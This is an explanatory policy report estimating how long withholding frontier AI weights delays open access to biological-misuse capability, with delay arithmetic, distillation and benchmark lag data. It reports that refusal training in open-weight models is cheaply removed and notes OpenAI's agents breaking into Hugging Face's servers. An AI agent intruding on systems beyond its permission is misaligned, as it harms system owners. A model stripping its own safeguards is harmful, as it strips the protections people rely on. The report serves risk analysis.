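# How much time withholding frontier AI weights buys against biological misuse when rivals release comparable models

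## Open weights, biological misuse and the question of delay

An AI developer that has trained a powerful model can sell access to it or publish the model itself as files that anyone may copy. The strongest models now hold a great deal of biological knowledge, and biosecurity researchers worry that one of them could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that shares this worry can keep its files private, but if a rival publishes a comparable model six months later, the first developer has delayed open access to the capability by six months at most. Much of the argument over publication is therefore about how long such a delay lasts and what anyone can do in that time.

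### What publication gives away

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of access. At the more restricted levels, models are closed, meaning the weights stay on the developer's machines. Customers send requests through a chat application or an interface for other programs, and some developers also let them adapt the model to their own purposes without giving them the weights. A model is open-weight when the developer makes its weights available for download.

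Open-weight is a looser term than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Licences can also carry conditions. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, lets people use, alter and redistribute its Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a firm that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Such terms bind businesses but will not deter someone planning a mass killing.

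The developer of a closed model controls access to its weights. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had found uses of Claude that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Every part of that response depended on a server that Anthropic controlled. When someone runs downloaded weights on their own hardware, no request passes through the developer's systems and the developer has no account to close.

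The developer also cannot take the weights back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete a file, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users. A determined user can look for a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix, because anyone who has downloaded the model can ignore a new version, whereas the operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its users at once.

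Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who holds the weights can undo this with some further training or by removing the parts of the model that produce refusals. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research institute, said in an October 2026 interview that her team had found this "actually pretty trivial and low-cost". CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the usual name for versions with refusals removed, which shows that the practice is common, though the count does not measure how capable those models are.

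The French developer Mistral says its Large 4 model refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on three standard tests, the highest rate of any open model. But the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) relates Mistral's warning that the protections on its own service do not carry over to copies that others host. The 96.6% figure describes the model as Mistral ships it, so a biosecurity planner can learn very little from it about a copy that someone has deliberately altered.

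Removing dangerous material from the training data may hold up better than other safeguards, because it leaves less for anyone to unlock. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. They also list the real-world performance of all these methods among the main gaps in the evidence. Guerra doubts that anyone will build a fully tamper-resistant model, and she points out that people get round the safeguards of closed models as well. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, because anyone attacking a closed model must work on the developer's servers, where the developer may notice, while someone with a downloaded copy can make as many attempts as they like in private.

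Not everyone can run the largest open-weight models on their own hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each still leaves about 1.4 terabytes, which is out of reach for practically any single consumer machine, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Those who can pay can rent servers instead. Size therefore keeps out some of the least equipped users, who also have the most to gain from expert advice.

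Withholding weights has drawbacks. Open weights let researchers inspect a model, let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data in-house, and let poorer institutions build on work they could not have paid for. They can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the guardrails on closed models misclassified its work as an attack. That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign, and disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

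Restraint also fails if someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better.

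### From information to an attack

Guerra describes information from a model as "one small step on what would be a long pathway". The attacker must obtain materials, design, build and test a biological agent, turn it into a usable weapon, and then release it. The attempt can fail at each stage for unrelated reasons. For example, a supplier may refuse an order, an experiment may fail without the experimenter being able to tell why, or the product may not survive outside the laboratory.

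A language model can help with the parts of this path where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. It can gather scattered literature, explain a procedure at the reader's level and suggest why a step went wrong. Most of the underlying information is already online, but Bengio and colleagues say a model provides it faster and fits it to the user's situation. It may also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists usually learn in the laboratory. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. That test measured answers about laboratory work, and a person given a good answer would still have to do the work.

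Novices still need equipment, controlled materials and manual skill, and some experts think these barriers stop most of them. However, the range of tasks AI can do is growing. AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision) can already operate specialised biology software and some laboratory equipment.

An attacker has to complete every stage, so the value of help with one stage depends on the attacker's chances at the others. As an invented example, suppose there are five stages and a person has an independent 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the odds at two of the stages to 75%, the overall chance rises to about 7%. The risk more than doubles, but failure is still by far the most likely outcome. If any stage remains impossible for that person, the model's help with the others makes no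 difference.

### Uplift, and the baseline it starts from

Uplift is how much using a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers estimate it by giving one group a model and another group only the internet, then comparing how they do on the same task. Because building a weapon would be illegal and dangerous, the tasks are harmless stand-ins, and someone has to judge how well success on them predicts success at the real task. Results up to early 2026 were mixed. Bengio and colleagues describe one study that found substantial uplift and several earlier ones, on weaker models, that found little or none.

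Uplift also depends on who receives it. At one extreme is a novice who tries to recreate a known agent. Novices lack nearly everything a general-purpose model can teach, and there are many of them. At the other extreme is an expert who tries to design an agent that does not exist in nature. The expert already has the laboratory skills and gains mainly speed or new designs, often from biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. Far fewer people could attempt this, but the result might be worse, since nobody would have prepared for it. Researchers disagree about whether AI helps novices or experts more, and the distinction is blurring as chat interfaces let people without specialist training use design tools.

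Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but will not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Such a state has its own scientists, so delaying open access to weights matters most against people who have no other source of expertise. Any estimate of what the delay achieves has to account for how many such people there are and how far they could get towards making a weapon.

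The second idea that the debate relies on is marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models, tools and published knowledge already pose. The same model can be dangerous to publish in one month and nearly harmless in another, depending on whether an equally capable open model is already available. If none is, publication makes the capability available sooner, by however long a rival would have taken to provide it.

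Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one developer's decision but a poor one for judging the combined effect of all developers' releases. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5% over the previous level, every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small, yet the risk ends up 63% higher than it began (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Bengio and colleagues make the same objection without this calculation. They add that the marginal risk of even a single release is hard to estimate, because so much depends on what people do with the model afterwards.

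### Who publishes and who withholds

At the end of 2026 the strongest open-weight models come mostly from China. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the first week of November, about twelve days after it first offered the model as a service, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek (V4), Alibaba (Qwen), Xiaomi, Tencent and MiniMax also release weights. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

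Western companies also publish model weights. These models include Mistral's Large 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open and the Inkling models from Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up. Amazon (2026) released a model named Ergo on 1 December. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019.

OpenAI still keeps its best model, GPT-6 Astra, closed. Anthropic keeps Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 closed, and Google keeps Gemini 4 Argon closed, though it publishes the weights of some smaller models. According to Mozilla, the top four models on one widely used index of general ability were closed on 1 September 2026, and the next four were open.

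Commercial motives partly explain the split. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing weights lets other companies supply the machines. This motive does not depend on a judgement about biological risk, and it remains just as strong when a competitor withholds its weights. With this many publishers in several countries, any delay lasts until the first of them catches up and publishes.

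### Months, and what they are worth

Mozilla reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap between the best closed and the best open models at about four months. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at generally six to 12 months. Both figures concern general ability, which may not match ability in biology. These current figures give a sense of scale, but they don't measure the delay a single developer or government gains by holding back, which also depends on what everyone else would have done.

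The value of those months depends partly on expected harm: how many people would try to misuse an open model in that time, how much it would raise their chances of success, and how many deaths would follow. It also depends on whether the world becomes harder to attack in the meantime. Guerra's team at RAND proposes four layers of defence: control over access to dangerous information, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond quickly and identify the attacker.

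A last invented example shows how the two parts interact. Suppose a dangerous capability could become openly available today, and a defence that neutralises it will be ready in 36 months regardless of what anyone publishes. Withholding the weights for four months would cut the exposure from 36 months to 32, a reduction of one ninth. If the defence were only four months away, the same delay would remove the exposure.

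## How to calculate the delay that one party's restraint buys

The calculation starts from a fixed level of AI capability, such as the ability to coach a novice through recreating a known virus. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes such a level from the frontier, which keeps moving and costs more to reach each year. An attacker needs only the fixed level, and the cost of matching it falls quickly once someone has reached it.

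Each developer has some date on which it could publish weights that reach the level. The world gets open access on the earliest date that anyone actually publishes. One publication is enough because, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, open weights spread quickly and irreversibly. The delay that a developer buys by holding back is therefore:

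delay = earliest date among all other publishers − the developer's own date, or zero if the result is negative

Suppose developer A could publish in January, B in May and C in July.

| Who holds back | Who publishes first | Delay bought |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, in May | 4 months |
| B | A, in January | none |
| A and B | C, in July | 6 months |
| B and C | A, in January | none |
| A, B and C | a fourth developer, if there is one | more than 6 months, if the fourth is slower than C |

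B's restraint adds no delay while A publishes, but it adds two months once A has held back. We therefore cannot add the delays from each party's restraint alone to find their combined delay, and we have to specify what A is doing when we estimate the delay from B's restraint.

Suppose A is the only American developer, and B and C are Chinese. A US ban on publishing such weights delays open access by four months, the same as A's own decision, since A is the only firm affected. A Chinese ban alone causes no delay, because A still publishes in January. If both governments ban publication, open access begins when a developer in another country publishes comparable weights. If a European firm could do that the following January, the two bans together would cause a twelve-month delay.

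A national rule gives a longer delay than one firm's restraint when the next firm able to publish is in the same country. If a second American firm, D, could publish in February, A's restraint alone would give a delay of only one month, while a US ban covering both firms would still give four.

### When nobody knows the rivals' dates

A developer has to guess when its rivals will publish. Suppose developer A has two rivals who work independently, and the time until each one publishes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of eight months. If a rival has not yet published, its chance of publishing in the coming month is the same however much time has passed. The chance that one rival has not published after *t* months is e^(−t/8). The chance that neither has is e^(−t/8) × e^(−t/8) = e^(−t/4), so the wait until the first one publishes is also exponential, with a mean of four months.

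If two rivals each take eight months on average to release a comparable model, the expected delay is four months, because open access begins when the first of them releases. Putting each rival's average date into the delay formula gives eight months, because it ignores the chance that one rival will be early. That chance grows with the number of rivals. With *n* such rivals the expected delay is 8/*n* months, so it falls to two months with four rivals and one month with eight. The actual delay can differ widely from the average. With two rivals, there is a 22% chance that it lasts less than a month and a 5% chance that it lasts more than a year.

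By the same arithmetic, a partial agreement adds less delay when there are more rivals. Persuading one of two rivals to hold back doubles the expected delay from four months to eight, while persuading one of eight adds about four days. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

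Several Chinese developers face the same export controls on chips, so their release dates are not fully independent. A shortage would slow them together and make the expected wait longer than 8/*n*. The exponential model does not account for the fact that a rival six months into training is probably closer to publishing than one that started yesterday.

### Where the closed-to-open lag gives the right answer

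People in this debate usually quote the capability lag, the time between the first closed model to reach a capability level and the first open-weight model to reach it. Epoch AI, for example, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. For a developer at the frontier, the lag is a fair estimate of the delay from withholding its weights. If it finishes its model in January and the first open equivalent appears in May, withholding has delayed open access by four months, provided the other closed developers withhold too.

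The lag overstates the delay from withholding weights when a firm is behind the frontier. If a rival releases comparable weights in May, a firm that reaches the same level in March can delay their availability by two months, and one that gets there in June adds no delay. Several frontier firms also cannot each claim the full lag and add the claims together. If two of them could have published in January and both held back, the total delay was four months, and either firm could have ended it alone by publishing.

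Measured lags also describe the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level). Published figures usually measure the backward-looking gap. A developer deciding whether to release its weights needs the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast that depends on its rivals' computing power and talent. For example, *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, but that race began in September 2024, and a developer deciding today faces different rivals.

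The two gaps can differ a lot. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that progresses through its own research and through ideas that leak from the leader, which close about 11% of the remaining gap each month. In the baseline case, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops, because there is less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. The six- and twelve-month figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the model to them, so they are not evidence about real laboratories. The model also assumes that the leader halts development. A developer that withholds its weights but keeps improving and selling its models still gives followers something to learn from, so it should expect a delay of less than twelve months.

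### How much distillation brings rivals forward

B's date, treated as fixed so far, may depend on what A does. The delay is therefore the date of open access if A withholds its weights minus the date if A publishes them. The most disputed influence on B's date is distillation, in which a developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them. This can happen even if A withholds its weights, as long as A sells access to the model.

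In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Toner cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. She thinks distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind.

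Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the best attempt to quantify the benefit of distillation, which it estimates in computing power. Many Chinese and open-model developers have about a tenth of the computing power of the frontier companies. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation narrows this gap several-fold without closing it. The evidence is thin. It includes Olmo 3, an open model that beat its peers with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training.

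Nobody seems to have measured the saving in months. As a rough conversion, if a rival's usable computing power doubles every six months, a threefold saving equals about nine and a half months of growth (6 × log₂ 3). This estimate treats computing power as the rival's only obstacle, so it probably overstates the effect.

The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, goes further, arguing in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that copying each American release explains a steady lag of a few months better than independent invention does. But the lag would also be steady if the ratio of computing power between the two sides stayed the same, which is Epoch AI's tentative explanation. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, suggests that acting against both distillation and evasion of chip export controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Because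 that estimate combines two policies, it gives little indication of the effect of acting against distillation alone.

People who train open models tend to think distillation helps less. Beren (2026), writing from Zyphra, a company that itself distils, says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the copied answers mostly give a model a starting point. He says the larger gains come later from reinforcement learning, where the model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees that distillation is losing importance. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came too late for its answers to have been used to train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two of the strongest Chinese models of mid-2026.

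Lambert expects distillation to help most when a model enters a field where American laboratories are far ahead. Dangerous biology could be such a field, though a closed service that refuses dangerous questions also gives a rival fewer answers to copy. According to Epoch, distilled models also often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recalled knowledge. These two limits suggest that distillation may save rivals less time in biology than in coding or mathematics, but nobody appears to have tested this.

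A developer could reduce the problem by selling its best model only to selected customers. Suppose B can publish in May only by distilling A's model, and neither B nor C would otherwise be ready before September. If A restricted access to its service as well as its weights, the delay would be eight months instead of four, but A would lose much of its revenue.

### Other ways in which rivals respond

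Withholding weights also slows rivals down, because they cannot build on them. If A publishes in January, B can start from A's weights and may reach the next level of ability in September instead of December. In that case, A's restraint would delay both the current level and the next, and a calculation that covers only the current level would miss part of the benefit.

Developers appear to build on one another's releases. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines Lab used data generated by Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its Inkling model. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* repeats industry hearsay that other Chinese laboratories keep up by refining DeepSeek's open models. A's restraint has less effect if another developer already publishes models nearly as good as A's.

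Rivals may also copy A's restraint or take advantage of it. Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after safety evaluations, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. If A's example made B 25% likely to hold back too, A's expected delay would rise from 4 months to 4.5 (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 6). Companies can also copy a rival's openness. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek's success with open ones, according to Epoch AI. A rival that sees an unserved market for open models might hurry, and if B brought its release forward to March, the delay would be only two months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that no common standard stops one company from publishing what another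 considers too dangerous to release.

### From the first open release to a cheap machine

After the first open release, more time passes before someone can run a model with that capability on ordinary equipment. Tse and colleagues argue that, until then, the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, though a professional team can upload a version without safeguards for everyone else.

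Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. This is an informal estimate, and there seems to be no measured figure for biology. Training costs fall at a comparable speed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to a given accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved roughly every six months.

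Shrinking an existing model reduces its ability. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On a test of graduate-level science questions, where guessing would score 25%, R1 scored 71.5%, a version with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

The delay for people with cheap hardware therefore needs its own calculation. Suppose a small version appears 18 months after the first large open release. If A publishes in January, the small version arrives in July of the following year. If A withholds and B publishes in May, it arrives in November of the following year, so A's restraint has again delayed it by four months. But if an unrelated developer trains a capable small model from scratch by September of that year, the delay falls to two months. As costs fall, more developers can also afford to compete.

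### One withheld model and a standing policy

Withholding a single model delays open access only to that model's capabilities, while a standing policy of keeping the best models closed delays open access to every new capability. Under such a policy, the best open models in any given month match the closed models of, say, four months earlier. This delay does not grow with time. After five years, each new capability still becomes openly available four months late, and the developer must keep withholding models to maintain that delay.

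If open models trail closed ones by a constant interval, each new closed model gives warning of what open models will soon be able to do. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", and Pilz and colleagues describe it as critical for preparing defences. Toner opposes trying to keep a dangerous capability out of reach indefinitely, because as the cost of reproducing it falls, a government would have to watch more and more people and equipment, and would still fail. She supports modest delays if governments use the time to prepare.

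The usable warning can be longer or shorter than the lag. If tests predict a capability six months before any closed model has it, a four-month lag becomes ten months of warning. But Pilz and colleagues note that developers may miss a dangerous capability at first. If developers take two months to find it, the same lag leaves only two months of warning.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could use the interval to apply their better models to defence. They are less hopeful about this in biology, where even a very good protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Toner accepts that the interval may prove too short. Her examples of how to use it include screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment, and many of them do not rely on AI.

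### The small-steps objection

The delay formula treats everyone else's conduct as fixed, as does any judgement of marginal risk. This leads to the objection that small steps can add up to a large rise in total risk, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Developers can also excuse their own releases by citing one another's. In the opening example, A can say that B will publish in May anyway, and B can say that C will publish in July, although the delay could have been six months if A and B had both withheld their weights.

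Defenders of the marginal-risk approach reply, correctly, that withholding a model that duplicates existing open ones would give up the model's benefits without protecting anyone. But a closed model should count towards the baseline for comparison only to the extent that a malicious user could get the same help from it despite its safeguards.

Developers still need to check separately how the increments add up. Tse and colleagues recommend that they periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. Developers could do this by setting a ceiling on risk relative to its level on a fixed starting date. If each release raises the risk by 5% and the ceiling is 25% above the starting level, the fifth release exceeds it (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28), even though that release raises the risk by the same percentage as the first. Tse and colleagues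 also make the acceptable level depend on how much harm society can absorb, so better defences could justify a higher ceiling.

Such a ceiling restrains only the developers who accept it. If A stops at the fifth release and B publishes an equivalent model four months later, the total risk still passes the ceiling, but A's restraint has delayed this by four months.

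## Benchmark measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

The four-month lag quoted so far comes from one research group's index. Other analysts' figures for models of the same period range from just over one month to ten months. Most of the spread comes from differences in which tests they use, how they decide that two models match, and which dates they count from.

### From test scores to months

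A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. No benchmark covers every kind of ability, and few evaluators run every model on every benchmark, so researchers combine many results into a single scale. They then look up when a closed model first reached an open model's position on that scale.

The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats AI models as the students. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

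pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and every additional 400 points of ability multiply its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 800 on this scale, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

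The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of its result on each task. As scaling01 explains, Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch can then place a model tested on only some of the benchmarks on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

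Closed models' scores rise in jumps, so an open model rarely matches an earlier closed one exactly, and the measured lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison. In the table behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. That falls between GPT-5 (August 2025), at 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), at 153.5. The lag is five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight counting from GPT-5.

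The lag can also be measured from a smooth line fitted through the record scores. This reduces the effect of accidents of timing, but it can also hide a real change of pace. For Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July 2026, scaling01 calculated a provisional ECI of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Comparison with the closed models on either side gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, while the fitted line gave 6.1 months.

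### Epoch's three months and four months

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the record scores of open and closed models since January 2023. Open models reached a given score 3.5 months later on average (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), though Epoch's headline gives the lag as about three months. At a given date, open models trailed by an average of 7 points (interval 0 to 14).

The lag varies widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and the gap reopened only when OpenAI released o1-mini in September. A developer who assumed a steady three-month lag would have been badly wrong in both cases.

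In its later estimate, Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these trials.

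This rule favours open models, because one that loses to a closed model in 94% of the trials still counts as its equal. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months. Both rules are reasonable, but the six-month figure is better for estimating the most likely date of catching up.

The gap in points also suggests a lag of more than four months. It averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Converting points to months is rough because progress is uneven. Epoch compared the earlier study's 7-point gap to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart.

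Averaging the gap over days can overstate how long a particular capability takes to reach open models. Suppose an open model matches a closed model that is four months old, and no better open model appears for another two months. The daily gap grows from four months to six over that time and averages five, although the delay for the matched capability was four months.

Epoch describes the gap as slightly larger than before, but its two figures are weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind. Epoch changed its method between the two studies, and four months is well within the earlier study's interval.

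### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares Chinese models with American ones. Since the strongest open models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, its results are also evidence about the gap between open and closed models.

CAISI's early reports gave benchmark scores but did not estimate the lag in months. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

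Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's newly released Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model to date, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Its standing against closed models varied greatly by subject, so any single estimate of its lag would have depended mainly on how much weight CAISI gave to each subject. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament it scored 93.1%, slightly more than GPT-5, which was three months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real faults in public software projects, it scored 56.2%, against 66.7% for Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months old. It also scored below Opus 4 on both cyber benchmarks.

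CAISI first quantified the gap in May 2026, when it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on the questions. These were a non-public part of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, a test CAISI built in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

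| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
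| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek's model scores about the same as Opus 4.6 on all five science and mathematics benchmarks. It scores well below Opus 4.6 on the cyber test and the two held-out tests, and those three results account for most of the eight-month gap.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) puts the overall ability of GLM-5.2, which was released on 16 June, close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months. The fall from eight months to six may not be real progress, because CAISI had changed its tests. The later evaluation omits abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek's model had done badly, and includes a new cyber benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro given the margins of error.

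### How far to trust the eight-month figure

CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is twice Epoch's average for the same months, and there are reasons to question it. CAISI evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. When it published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This gives CAISI a motive to find a large gap. Outsiders cannot check PortBench because its questions are private. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from only part of the test.

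CAISI's equal weighting of the five domains is also debatable, because abstract reasoning, with one benchmark in the table, counts as much as mathematics, with three. A suite of only the science and mathematics tests would have put DeepSeek V4 Pro within three months of the frontier model it matched. The weighting matters for biological misuse because FrontierScience and GPQA include biology, unlike PortBench.

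CAISI has good answers to some of these criticisms. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, and it published DeepSeek's ties as well as its losses. The ties in mathematics are also weak evidence that the models are equally able, because those tests are now too easy to separate strong models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model that CAISI rates slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro overall, scores at least 90% on all three.

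CAISI downloaded the open models' weights, ran them on rented servers with each developer's recommended settings, and reproduced the developer's published result on one or two benchmarks. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. It gave all models the same limits on agentic tasks.

The best outside check on CAISI's measurements is in cyber ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable there as Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute matched GLM-5.2 to the same model using its own tests. This agreement makes it less likely that CAISI tilts its tests to exaggerate the American lead. The eight-month estimate seems fair for a broad mix of abilities that includes long practical tasks, but it probably overstates how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed in scientific knowledge.

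### The lag in cyber ability

Cyber ability has more independent estimates of the lag between open and closed models than any other dangerous capability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks ranged from novice work to problems for specialists with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each one. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

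UK AISI also put the models in simulated company networks and measured how far they got through a complete attack. The main test has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

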